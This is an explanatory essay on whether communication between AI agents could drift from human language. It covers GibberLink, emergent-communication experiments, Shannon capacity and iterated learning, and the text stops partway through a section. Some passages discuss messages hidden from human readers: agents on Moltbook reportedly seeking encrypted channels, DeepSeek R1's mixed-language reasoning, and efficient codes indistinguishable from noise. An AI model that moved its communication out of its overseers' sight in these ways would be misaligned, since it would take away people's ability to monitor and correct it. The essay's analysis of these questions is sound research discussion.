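# Could communication between future artificial and hybrid intelligences become far removed from human language?

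## What would make a way of communicating far from human language?

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, now exchange large numbers of messages with one another, mostly in English or another human language. But machines do not particularly need a language suited to human mouths and ears, and researchers in several fields have asked how far machine communication could move away from human language and whether people could still follow it. In February 2025, a small piece of software called GibberLink brought the question to a wide public. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, two engineers at Meta, wrote it in a day at a programming contest in London.

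Their demonstration video begins as an ordinary phone call, according to heise online's *When AI talks to AI*. A hotel's voice assistant answers, and the caller says it is an AI agent trying to book a room for its user. The hotel's assistant replies that it is an AI agent too and proposes switching to GibberLink. The two then exchange bursts of warbling tones, which viewers can follow only by reading the subtitles. TechCrunch's *GibberLink lets AI agents call each other in robo-language* (2025) reports that the video had more than 15 million views on X within about a week.

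Neither assistant invented anything. Starkov said in a question-and-answer post, reproduced in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Gibberlink*, that he and Pidkuiko had told both assistants to switch if they believed the other side was also an AI agent. Each assistant could call a software function once it had worked out that the other party was an AI and the other party had agreed to switch. The function ended the voice call and continued the conversation through ggwave, a free software library that turns text into tones and back, much as dial-up modems did with data in the 1980s.

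The tones carry mundane messages. *Gibberlink*, a page by ElevenLabs, the voice-software company that hosted the contest, gives the sample message `{"guests":2,"check_in":"2025-04-12"}`, meaning two guests arriving on 12 April 2025. Anyone who plays the video to ggwave's public web page can read every message as text.

The tones carry words at roughly the pace of speech. The library's documentation, PyPI's *ggwave*, gives a rate of 8 to 16 bytes a second. An English word takes about six bytes, including the space after it, so the library could send 80 to 160 words a minute. If the rest of the hotel call goes faster than a spoken one, that is mostly because the messages are terse. The larger saving is in computation, since neither machine has to synthesise or transcribe a voice. Starkov and Pidkuiko's own estimate, given to TechCrunch, is that this could cut computing costs by a factor of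 ten or more.

Pidkuiko prefers to compare ggwave to a barcode that works over sound. He told Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Can AI chatbots speak in their own 'secret' language?*, that people see only black and white patches in a QR code and that nobody finds QR codes frightening. Engineers who work on sending data by sound also treat ggwave as a way to transmit data. Putz et al. (2026), in *Evaluating Acoustic Data Transmission Schemes for Ad-Hoc Communication Between Nearby Smart Devices*, compared eight such schemes, two of which were ggwave in its audible and inaudible settings.

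### Form, structure and meaning

The reaction to GibberLink failed to distinguish several ways of differing from human language that can vary separately. Here, a code is any shared system of signals that lets a receiver learn something from a sender, whether or not it counts as a language. A code can differ from human language in form, because the signals themselves, as sounds, symbols or numbers, may be unlike words. It can also differ in structure, which is how the signals combine, or in meaning, which is the set of distinctions the code makes.

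GibberLink is far from English in form but close to it in meaning. The philosopher Matti Eklund, in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, calls differences in form relatively trivial, and extends the point to creatures that might communicate by electric impulses or smells. A more extreme example appears in *AI-Invented Tonal Languages* (2025), a thought experiment that gives each letter its own musical semitone, on a scale that runs past 20 kilohertz, beyond the range of adult hearing. Although people couldn't hear the highest notes, the messages would still be spelled-out text. Human languages also differ widely in form. American Sign Language uses no sound, yet its structure follows largely the same rules as that of spoken languages, as an interview in Scientific American points out, though a signer can express more things at once.

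The clearest example of distance in structure comes from two chatbots that Facebook trained in 2017 to bargain over books, hats and balls. One of them would produce a line such as "i i can i i i everything else". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates this as an offer to take three and leave the other bot everything else. The offer itself is simple. The words are all English but the grammar is not, and repetition seems to replace the number an ordinary sentence would use. Eklund cites a more extreme example from fiction, a Jorge Luis Borges story about a language without nouns, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". He notes that even this language stays within familiar linguistic categories, because verbs take over the role of nouns.

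Distance in meaning is harder to illustrate, since any example has to be put into English first. One modest example comes from the Scientific American interview. People divide the space around them into left, right, ahead and behind, which matches the symmetry of the human body. A creature with three hands might have words for left, right and the direction of its other hand. It could pronounce that third word like an English one and use it in English sentences, which would keep the code close to English in form and structure, but the word would still mark a distinction that English speakers have never had a reason to draw.

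People who design communication between agents make a similar division. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a 2025 standard that lets agents from different companies find one another and share out tasks, has separate layers for communication, syntax and semantics. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) explains these layers as whether the agents can talk at all, whether they are speaking the same language, and whether they understand what they mean. The match is loose, since the syntactic layer also covers workflow, but it suggests that the distinctions are useful in practice. Bonnet reports in *Universal languages* that Nikhil Mahant, who writes on the philosophy of language, uses four features instead of three: signs, structure, semantics and pragmatics (the part of communication that depends on context). Context matters in GibberLink too, where the record with two guests and a date counts as a booking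 request only because the two assistants had already established, in English, that one of them wanted a hotel room.

How far a message is from human language is a separate matter from whether outsiders can read it. If two agents encrypt a note in plain English, its structure and meaning stay English, but nobody without the key can read it. In early 2026 several news outlets reported that agents on Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post, were asking for encrypted channels. Kahn thinks the agents were most likely imitating science fiction and the many human requests for private messages in their training text. A researcher checked the three most widely shared screenshots, traced two to human accounts that were marketing messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. Even if the requests had been genuine, encryption would have hidden the agents'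 conversation without making their language any less human. GibberLink, by contrast, sounds strange to people, but anyone can decode it with a free decoder.

### Natural, artificial and mixed intelligences

Olaf Witkowski raised the general question in 2018, before GibberLink, in *How hyperconnected AIs can invent new languages to learn faster than ever*. He asked how future forms of intelligence will communicate, "whether they are natural, artificial, or a mixture of both", and "How distant will their communication system be from human language?" Witkowski works on artificial life, which studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, and he came to the question as much from animal signals and network engineering as from linguistics. From that perspective, human language is one communication system among many. He suspected that machines on very fast networks would design their own languages,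 and he based his argument on the geometry of packing spheres in many dimensions.

Language models exchange most of today's messages between artificial intelligences. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text, mostly written by people, to predict how a text will continue. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a model might handle "unreadable" as "un", "read" and "able". To choose the next token, the model converts the tokens so far into long lists of numbers and recalculates those lists through many layers of computation. The list that represents the input at a given point in this process is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's output to score every token in its vocabulary, then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

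A language model's input and output are close to human language, but it works in numbers in between. A voice assistant also converts speech to tokens at the start and tokens back to speech at the end. GibberLink removed the speech but kept the text. Some newer systems remove the text as well and pass hidden states or similar data directly between models, which researchers call latent communication.

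Models also write text mainly for their own use, such as the chain of thought in which a model works through a problem before it answers. People can usually read this text. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, the developers rewarded right answers whether or not a person could follow the reasoning. Nilsson-Julien reports that the model began to switch between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning, and became worse at finding answers when the developers held it to one language. A bilingual reader would have had little trouble following the mixed text, but some observers worried about what the same kind of training might do if it went further.

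Witkowski's "mixture of both" is now usually called hybrid intelligence, and definitions of it vary. *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021) reserves the term for systems in which people and AI together reach complex goals, do better than either could alone, and keep improving by learning from each other. Another definition, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) quotes, emphasizes augmenting human intellect instead of replacing it. That survey gives the example of AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go from many recorded games and from which human players then learned new ideas about Go. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) places systems on a scale by how tightly the human and the machine are coupled, and by which of them directs the other.

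The scale is the most useful of these for questions about communication, because it ranges from a team of people and agents who send each other notes to a brain linked directly to a computer. The requirement of mutual learning also matters, because if each side has to learn from the other, something both can use must pass between them, and it need not be words. Go players, for example, learned from AlphaGo largely by studying its moves.

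### How a message can defeat a reader

Suppose a person intercepts a message between two machines and can't understand any of it. This could happen for at least three different reasons, which look the same at first.

The simplest reason a message can be hard to understand is that its code is unfamiliar. The reader does not know what each signal stands for or how the signals combine, but would understand the message once someone explained. This is the only reason a listener can't understand GibberLink. It also seems to be the only reason the Facebook chatbots were hard to understand, since their odd line about "everything else" is a plain offer in Kahn's translation. A decoder, a dictionary or some lessons would solve the problem, though getting them can be anything from trivial to enormously difficult.

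A message may also be too long or too dense for a reader who knows the code completely. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need almost 67 hours to read a million words of clear English. Even a short message can be hard to grasp if it is dense. Witkowski simulated agents whose signals varied along as many as 100 dimensions at once. A picture can show two or three dimensions, and colours and line styles can add a fourth and a fifth, but he found that these additions usually do little to help intuition. He had written the simulation himself, so the difficulty was not due to unfamiliarity with the code.

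Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, distinguishes direct from indirect understanding. Someone who understands an utterance directly takes in its content on hearing it, as people do with their native language. Someone who understands it indirectly knows that it means such and such, as a traveller might with a phrasebook. A decoder gives a human reader only indirect understanding. Whether the reader can get from there to direct understanding depends on how much they must hold in mind at once to follow the message.

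The remaining possibility is that the message has no equivalent in human concepts, because its distinctions depend on a way of dividing up the world that people do not share. A phrase could not explain these distinctions, as it can when a language only lacks a word. English has no word for the direction of a third hand, for example, but that phrase explains the idea well enough, and English could adopt a word for it. *Xenosemantic Fieldwork*, a chapter on how linguists might study an extraterrestrial language, warns that an alien mind might organise its thoughts so differently that the usual method, asking speakers what they would say in a given situation, could be difficult.

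Philosophers disagree about what this failure would be. For Eklund, an alien language would have expressions with kinds of meaning not found in any human language, and it would present the world as having a different kind of structure. Richardson thinks that human languages can represent anything that any language can. On his account, a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental resources that people never use to understand human languages, and a person without those resources could know what every sentence meant but still be unable to think the way its speakers do.

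## Why might fast machine channels favour codes unlike speech?

Speech carries information much more slowly than a cable or radio link can, and Witkowski suspected that a code for these faster channels would look quite different from one suited to the mouth and ear. His argument draws on information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal can carry. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

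### How fast people communicate

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading translations of the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. The languages differed considerably in speaking speed and in information per syllable, but these differences largely cancelled out. The average information rate was about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

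That figure is the average speaking rate, 6.6 syllables a second, multiplied by the information per syllable, which measures how hard the next syllable is to guess. Coupé and colleagues estimated the second number from large collections of written text. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* compares a syllable that carries 5 bits to a choice among 32 possible syllables, and one that carries 8 bits to a choice among 256. Basque was lowest, at 4.8 bits per syllable, and Vietnamese highest, at 8.0. People generally speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. Coupé and colleagues suggest that a dense language spoken fast would be hard to pronounce and follow, while a sparse one spoken slowly would force people to hold long stretches in memory.

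Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate a lower rate, about 10 bits per second, for human behaviour in general. They count only the choices that matter to a task, so for a typist copying English they ignore how hard the keys are struck. A skilled typist types about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The same method gives 13 bits per second for listening to a talk at a comfortable pace. Even a champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in only about 18 bits per second.

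These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Coupé and colleagues calculated how hard a syllable is to guess for someone who knows only the previous syllable in the same word. A listener who also knows the rest of the sentence and the topic would guess better, so each syllable would give that listener less information. Zheng and Meister consider 39 bits per second an overestimate for this reason.

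Neither number measures how much a person understands. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, Jiang (2026) points out that a few words can call up a lot of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. He also leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that their behaviour doesn't reveal.

On either estimate, machines can communicate far faster than people can speak. A home wireless network running at 100 megabits per second carries about 2.5 million times as much information as speech does at 39 bits per second. GibberLink doesn't use this extra capacity, since its tones carry words at roughly the pace of speech.

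### Signals as points in space

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, treated signals geometrically in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949), and his approach helps show what a faster channel offers. A signal amounts to a list of measurements. Just as two numbers fix a place on a map and three fix a place in a room, a list of n numbers fixes a point in a space of n dimensions. Distances in that space follow the same rule as on a map. A signal with a bandwidth of W cycles per second takes 2W measurements a second to describe, so the number of dimensions rises quickly. In Shannon's example, an hour of television at 5 million cycles per second is a single point in a space of 36 billion dimensions.

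Noise moves the point, so the receiver gets one near the one the sender chose, within what Tsukerman (2015), in *Communication and ball packing*, calls an error ball. The two sides therefore agree in advance on a limited vocabulary of points, and the receiver assumes the sender meant whichever is nearest. If the balls around two points overlap, the receiver may pick the wrong one. Scientific American's *Why You Should Care about High-Dimensional Sphere Packing* compares this to spelling a name over a bad phone line, where B and P sound alike but "bravo" is hard to mistake for anything else.

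Points far from the centre of the space take more power to transmit, so the sender can't keep spreading them apart. A good code therefore fits as many balls as possible into a limited region without overlap. Mathematicians call this the sphere-packing problem, and stacking oranges in a crate is an everyday example.

Comparing volumes gives an upper limit on the number of balls. In the simplest version of the channel, which Shannon used in *Probability of Error for Optimal Codes in a Gaussian Channel* (1959), the sender chooses one number at a time and the channel adds random noise that follows a bell curve, known as Gaussian noise. Let S be the average signal power per dimension and N the average noise power. Over n dimensions, the received points lie in a ball with a radius of about √(n(S + N)), and the noise around each sent point fills a ball with a radius of about √(nN). The volume of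 a ball in n dimensions grows with the nth power of its radius. The large ball therefore has room for at most about (1 + S/N)^(n/2) of the small ones. Taking the logarithm to base 2 and dividing by n gives Shannon's formula:

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per dimension

C is the channel capacity, the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably. The comparison of volumes shows only that no code can exceed this rate. Shannon also proved that codes can come as close to it as anyone likes.

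Suppose the signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise. Then 1 + S/N is 16, its base-2 logarithm is 4, and half of that is 2 bits per dimension. In 10 dimensions, a receiver could tell apart at most about 2^20 signals, or a million. In 100 dimensions, the limit is about 2^200, a number with 61 digits.

Only long codes come near the limit. A sender could carry two bits in each number by choosing separately among four evenly spaced levels, which in 10 dimensions also makes about a million signals. But at this noise level the receiver would misread about 6% of the numbers, so nearly half of all ten-number signals would contain an error, and almost every hundred-number signal would. A better code spreads each message across all the numbers, so the receiver can use the whole list to correct a mistake in any part of it. This works best with long lists because the noise averages out. The total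 noise typically varies by about 45% either way in a ten-number signal, but by only about 1.4% in a signal of 10,000 numbers. The receiver of the longer signal therefore knows almost exactly how far the noise has moved the point, though not in which direction.

However, balls fit together badly in high dimensions. According to Scientific American, the best arrangement of circles fills about 91% of a flat surface, and the best stack of oranges fills about 74% of ordinary space. The best packing fills 25% of the space in 8 dimensions and less than 1% in 24. If codes had to keep their balls from overlapping, they would fall well short of Shannon's limit. Codes near the limit let the balls overlap in places where noise rarely moves a signal. Errors are then rare but still possible, which is enough to satisfy Shannon's theorem.

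The formula also shows why a different kind of code suits a wide channel. If the sender in the example doubles the power in one dimension, capacity rises from 2 bits to about 2.5. Putting the same extra power into a second dimension instead raises capacity to 4 bits. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), an astronomy paper on the search for galaxy-wide civilisations, makes the general point that very strong signals waste energy, because capacity rises only with the logarithm of power. An efficient sender on a wide channel would therefore use many dimensions at once, each at modest power, whereas a human speaker produces one syllable after another and can vary only a few features of each sound.

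Shannon showed that any system that fully uses a wide channel suffers from a threshold effect. The message arrives almost intact until noise passes a critical level, beyond which it becomes very badly distorted.

### Witkowski's evolved codes

An engineer can design a dense packing, but Witkowski wanted to see what would happen if agents had to find one themselves, so he simulated the evolution of codes. Each agent inherited a genotype that listed the points it used as signals. The agents communicated over randomly generated small-world networks, in which most links are local but a few long ones keep any two agents only a few steps apart. An agent's score depended on how many messages it delivered during its lifetime that mattered to other agents. Mutation and selection then produced the next generation. Witkowski ran the simulation for channels with 1 to 100 dimensions.

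In a two-dimensional channel, 500 generations produced a recognisable packing, and the longer the simulation ran, the closer the codes came to a dense one. Across the whole range of experiments, the evolved codes were consistently worse than those calculated with a numerical method that simulates hard balls growing and pushing against one another until they settle into a dense arrangement. Many of the evolved codes were also jammed, meaning the balls had locked one another in place.

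Jamming might explain part of the shortfall, although Witkowski does not draw that conclusion. In a jammed code, a small change to one signal tends to push it into a neighbour's ball. Mutation would then make the code worse even where a complete rearrangement would greatly improve it. This is in tension with his previous post, *Transitions in distributed intelligence*, which argues that the best communication systems can keep evolving into better ones. He describes the findings in both posts as preliminary.

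Witkowski concludes from the simulation that future intelligences "may invent novel linguistic structures in high-dimensional spaces", and that new ways of communicating may bring unexpected jumps in problem solving. The results support a narrower conclusion, suggesting that selection for getting messages through is enough to spread a code across a channel's dimensions without anyone designing the code.

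The simulation provides little evidence about language, because each point in it is a complete signal, so the agents had no words to combine and no grammar to invent. The agents were scored on delivering messages, not on using them to solve problems, so the predicted jumps in problem solving remain untested. The evolved codes also did worse than the calculated ones at every number of dimensions, which makes the simulation weak support for the idea that agents left to themselves will find a nearly optimal code. Experiments in which neural networks must learn a code to complete a task together are a better test of what agents invent.

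### Why an efficient message looks like noise

If machines used a nearly optimal code, an eavesdropper might not recognise the signal as a message. Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, begin with Shannon's measure of information, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible message. With no other constraints, this measure is greatest when every message is equally likely. A long stream of such messages looks completely random to anyone who doesn't know the code.

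In English, U nearly always follows Q, so a reader learns almost nothing from it and a sender could leave it out. Morse code saves time in a similar way by giving E, the most common letter, a single dot. Each time a sender exploits a regularity like this, the message gets shorter and what remains gets harder to predict. A thousand characters of English usually take up 8,000 bits on a computer, but an ideal compression program would need only about 1,000, or about one bit per character. An outsider who looked for patterns in those 1,000 bits would find none, because the program would already have used any pattern to shorten the message.

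Lachmann and colleagues extend this result to radio and light. They ask how much information a transmitter can send with a fixed amount of energy, a problem with the same mathematical form as one that physicists had already solved for heat. The most efficient transmission has the spectrum of black-body radiation, the glow that an ideal object gives off because it is warm. Nobody could distinguish the transmission from that glow without the key to the code. They calculate that a transmitter and a receiver of one square metre each, placed a metre apart, could exchange about 1.6 × 10^21 bits per second using one watt. They present this as a thought experiment and do not show how to reach the limit.

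Practical transmissions are easier to spot because they usually include some repetition so that the receiver can correct errors. In Scientific American's simplest example, the sender writes "yes" as 111 and "no" as 000, and an eavesdropper would soon notice that the digits come in threes. Real error-correcting codes are subtler, but many also have regularities that a patient analyst can look for.

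### From channel capacity to language

A message can look like noise and still encode human language, as encrypted English does. The right program would turn the 1,000 compressed bits in the example back into the original English sentences.

The wider argument has the same problem. Capacity limits how many signals a receiver can tell apart, not what they mean. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A million points in ten dimensions could stand for a million English words or a million things nobody has named.

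An efficient code can carry messages written in an existing human language. When a phone loads an English web page, the text usually arrives compressed, encrypted and spread over many radio frequencies, and the phone then rebuilds the same English sentences. Shannon's theory implies that, for long messages between one sender and one receiver, one program can compress the text and another can protect it against noise while the channel still runs close to its capacity. Two agents could therefore get nearly all the benefit of a fast channel while writing every message in English. Of the three kinds of distance, the argument from capacity strongly supports distance in form but provides almost no evidence about distance in meaning.

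Very fast channels may even reduce the pressure on agents to change their language. A link of 100 megabits per second can carry a million words of ordinary English in about half a second, far faster than a person can read them. Agents with such a link would have little reason to shorten their English to speed up transmission, though they might still want to save the computing time needed to produce and process the words.

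In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) point out that optimal codes generally lack the word-by-word structure of human language, and they investigate why human languages have it. A Huffman code, for example, keeps the average message short by giving the most common messages the shortest strings. In such a code, a single form like "vek" might mean "a cat with a dog", with no part of it standing for the cat.

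Futrell and Hahn argue that human language is shaped by people's need to predict what comes next in a sequence of sounds, with limited memory for what came before. They measure this burden as predictive information, which is how much of the past a listener must use to predict the future as well as possible. In one simulation, messages encoded the results of three weighted coin tosses in three binary digits. Of all the unambiguous codes, those that gave each coin its own digit, much as a sentence gives each idea its own word, had the lowest predictive information. Actual languages also tend to keep predictive information low. When Futrell and Hahn scrambled the sounds within words in 61 languages, it rose in every one.

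If word-by-word structure comes from limits on human memory, then machines with more memory might not need it. The explanation also assumes that messages consist of one symbol after another, but a machine can send thousands of numbers at once. This seems a better reason than capacity alone to expect machine codes to differ in structure from speech. But machines may share some of the human limits. Futrell and Hahn note that neural networks built to process sequences also struggle to learn languages in which related parts are far apart.

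Speed could also affect meaning, though less directly. A person who can express only about ten bits per second has to choose what matters and leave the rest to context. They might say that a room is cold, while a machine on a fast link could send the reading from every sensor in the building. A language model's hidden state can likewise hold far more information than the one token the model selects from it. With that much capacity, agents could make much finer distinctions than words do. Whether those distinctions would be useful depends on the agents' tasks, which Shannon's theory does not cover.

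*The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) argues for "post-Shannon" networks, whose designers would take account of what messages mean and what they are for in order to cut traffic drastically. One method is message identification, in which the receiver learns only whether the sender chose one particular message, not which of the possible messages it was. A code on such a network could leave out every distinction that made no difference to the receiving machine's task, and people might not have words for all the distinctions that remained.

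## What do agents invent when they start with no language?

Witkowski's simulation rewarded agents for delivering messages, regardless of their purpose. Other experiments give two agents a task that neither can do alone, a set of signals with no preset meaning, and a reward for success. Researchers use the term "emergent communication" for the codes that develop.

### How reward can create a convention

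The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest such task in 1969. One player, the sender, sees which of two states the world is in and chooses one of two signals, which have no meaning at the start. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver picks it. For instance, the sender might see whether it is raining and show a red or a blue light, and the receiver then decides whether to take an umbrella.

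*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a standard model of learning in which the players draw balls from urns. The sender has one urn for rain and one for dry weather, each starting with a red ball and a blue ball. The receiver has an urn for each light, starting with one ball for taking the umbrella and one for leaving it. Both players draw at random, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind they drew.

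Suppose it rains, and by chance the sender draws red and the receiver takes the umbrella. The sender's rain urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of a red light in rain rises from a half to two thirds. The receiver's red urn changes in the same way, so the receiver would now leave the umbrella at home only a third of the time after a red light, but still half the time after a blue one. Blue is therefore more likely to earn a reward in dry weather, and over many rounds red tends to become the signal for rain and blue the signal for dry. If the first lucky draw had been blue, the opposite code would probably have developed and worked just as well.

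Lewis's game also has stable outcomes in which the players communicate badly. If the sender always shows red and the receiver always takes the umbrella, neither can gain by changing alone, yet the light carries no information. With more than two states, the players can settle on a code that gives some states the same signal.

Each signal in this game stands for a whole situation. Human languages are mostly compositional, which means that a message's meaning follows from its parts and their arrangement. Kirby (2017) gives the example of "cyan pentagon" in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. The phrase did not appear in any of the books Google had indexed, but anyone who knows both words can understand it at once.

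A code can look compositional to an observer even when the receiver doesn't interpret it compositionally. In one of Freeborn's examples, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and another signals the colour, much like a noun and an adjective. But in the usual model, the receiver learns a separate response to each pair of signals, so if the colour signal is lost, it can't work out the garment from the remaining signal. Freeborn's solution is a receiver that learns from each signal individually.

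### Codes that work but do not resemble language

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have often run these games with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. In a referential game, a sender network is given a target, such as a picture, and produces a message in arbitrary symbols. A receiver network uses the message to pick the target from a set of candidates. Training adjusts the numbers in both networks to make correct choices more likely.

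By 2017 several groups had reported that agents in such games invented codes that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) examined when this happens in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Their game used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent saw an object. The other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each.

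The agents trained on 80% of the objects, and Kottur and colleagues tested them on the rest. A compositional code should carry over to the new objects, which are only new combinations of familiar attributes. The agents scored 100% on the training objects in all three versions of the game, but their scores on new objects differed greatly:

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Does the answering agent remember the first question? | Both attributes right on new objects |
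| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a red, filled triangle. This code was no help with a new object, because the agents had never agreed on a pair for it.

In the second version, the answering agent had just enough symbols to give each colour, shape and style its own. The agents still didn't use the symbols that way, and the second answer had no meaning without the first. Each symbol got a stable use only when the answering agent had four symbols and no memory of the previous question. The questioning agent then used "Y" to ask for the shape and "X" to ask for the colour, and the answer "1" meant triangle in reply to Y and blue in reply to X.

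A compositional code would have earned full reward in the first version too, but so would many other codes. The reward depended only on objects the agents had already met, so nothing favoured the code that would generalise. Tighter limits do not always help. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports later findings that compositionality needs limits that are neither too tight nor too loose. If the channel is too narrow, agents cannot encode the parts separately, and if the networks have too much capacity, they can memorise whole messages.

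Signals may also mean something quite different from what an observer would guess. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated a game in which the sender compares photographs of two kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sends one of 100 symbols to identify the target. A person would name the object. The receiver saw the same two photographs in one version and different photographs of the same two kinds of thing in a harder version, where the sender could not rely on the details of one picture.

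The agents received the photographs as numerical descriptions from an image-recognition network. After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these descriptions with random numbers, so there was no longer any object to name. Agents trained on identical photographs still chose the right set of random numbers 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs did so 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These scores come from the best training run for each game.

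When Bouchacourt and Baroni switched the target from one noise input to the other, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that the symbols expressed comparisons between the two inputs, perhaps something like "the one with more of this property". The agents had also stopped grouping things as people do. The sender's internal representations of two avocado photographs had become dissimilar, while those of a cabin in a field and a telephone had become almost identical.

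This code is far from English in meaning, since its distinctions do not match the categories that English names. Researchers might still be able to explain it, perhaps in a short phrase, if they identified the property that the agents were comparing.

Message lengths can also differ from human usage. In every human language studied, more frequent words tend to be shorter, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether neural networks would follow it. A speaker network had to identify one of 1,000 items to a listener network, using a string of up to 30 symbols. The items' frequencies resembled those of words, with the most common item appearing 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

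The networks learned to communicate with over 99% accuracy, but almost all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common items had the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, counting common items more heavily. The same average was 3.7 for common English words and 2.3 for the most efficient possible code. An earlier survey of human and animal communication had found no system significantly inefficient in this way.

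Chaabouni and colleagues traced the pattern to the listener. Untrained speaker networks showed no preference for long messages, but untrained listener networks responded more distinctly to different long messages than to different short ones, which made the long ones easier to tell apart. The speaker faced no penalty for extra symbols, so training led to long messages. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when length took no extra effort.

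### Adding effort and impatience

If agents use long messages for common items because length takes them no effort, penalizing each symbol should make those messages shorter. Chaabouni and colleagues added such a penalty, and common items did get short messages. The average message fell to 7.2 symbols, but that was still about twice the English figure, and fewer training runs succeeded.

*LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) helped explain why the messages had been so long. An ordinary listener network relied on only about three of the 30 symbols, nearly all of them at the end. Rita and colleagues therefore made the listener "impatient" by having it guess after every symbol and rewarding early correct guesses. They also made the speaker "lazy" by adding a penalty on length that took effect only once the agents were communicating well. Together, these changes cut the average message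 length from 29.6 symbols to 5.5, this time counting every item equally. Common words in the four human languages used for comparison also averaged 5.5 letters.

Impatience alone gave common items shorter messages, but the messages remained long overall. Laziness alone had almost no effect. The useful symbols were at the end, so shortening the messages reduced accuracy, which switched off the penalty on the speaker. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that such a penalty is enough. The results probably differ because Chaabouni and colleagues kept their penalty on throughout training, so the agents could not avoid it by communicating badly.

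Machines can face similar constraints. A language model takes computing time to produce each token, and a robot may have to act before a message ends. Agents could therefore develop short messages for common meanings even if their developers don't try to make them imitate people.

### Passing a code to new learners

Children learn every human language from a small sample of its possible sentences, a limit Kirby calls a bottleneck. A word unrelated to any other survives only if the learner hears it, but a regular pattern can survive if the learner hears a few examples and generalises. Researchers use the term iterated learning when people learn a behaviour by watching others who learned it the same way.

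Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tried this with people. They made up random words for 27 pictures of moving objects that differed in shape, colour and type of movement. The first participant studied about half the words, then named all 27 pictures. The next participant learned from those answers, and so on through ten people. None of them knew about the chain, and they believed they were copying an "alien" language.

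In all four chains, the languages became much easier to learn. Some later participants reproduced theirs perfectly, including the names of pictures they hadn't studied. They could do so because the languages had shrunk from 27 words to between two and five, too few to distinguish most of the pictures. In one, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge" and everything that moved in a spiral was called "poi".

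The researchers then repeated the experiment but prevented this solution. Whenever a participant used one word for several pictures, they kept only one of those pictures in the next person's lesson. The final languages had between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, with one exception.

A later experiment, reported in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015), replaced this artificial filter with real communication. Pairs of people learned a language and used it in a referential game before the next pair learned it from them. As Kirby describes, the languages became compositional, because they had to be simple for new learners while keeping enough distinct words for the game. When one pair played throughout, with no new learners, the original random words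 hardly changed.

The participants already spoke compositional languages and may have copied their structure, so Kirby and colleagues also simulated learners who knew no language. The simulation gave the same pattern of results, but the learners were built to prefer languages that have short descriptions. It therefore shows that such a preference, combined with communication, is enough to produce this pattern, but not that any particular machine would have the preference.

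Limited memory is a plausible source of that preference in people. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked participants to memorise meaningless sequences, then trained each new participant on what the previous one had recalled. The sequences developed statistical properties like those of language, including reusable chunks, although nobody was trying to communicate.

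### Language models as learners

Language models make an interesting comparison because they can look back at thousands of words of text without memorising them. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave copies of Llama 3 70B a task modelled on the human experiments. The copies saw text descriptions of one, two or three shapes in one of three colours, with 27 combinations in all. They learned random words for 15 of these from a list in their prompt. Two copies then played a referential game for four rounds, while their word lists changed, and finally named all 27 combinations.

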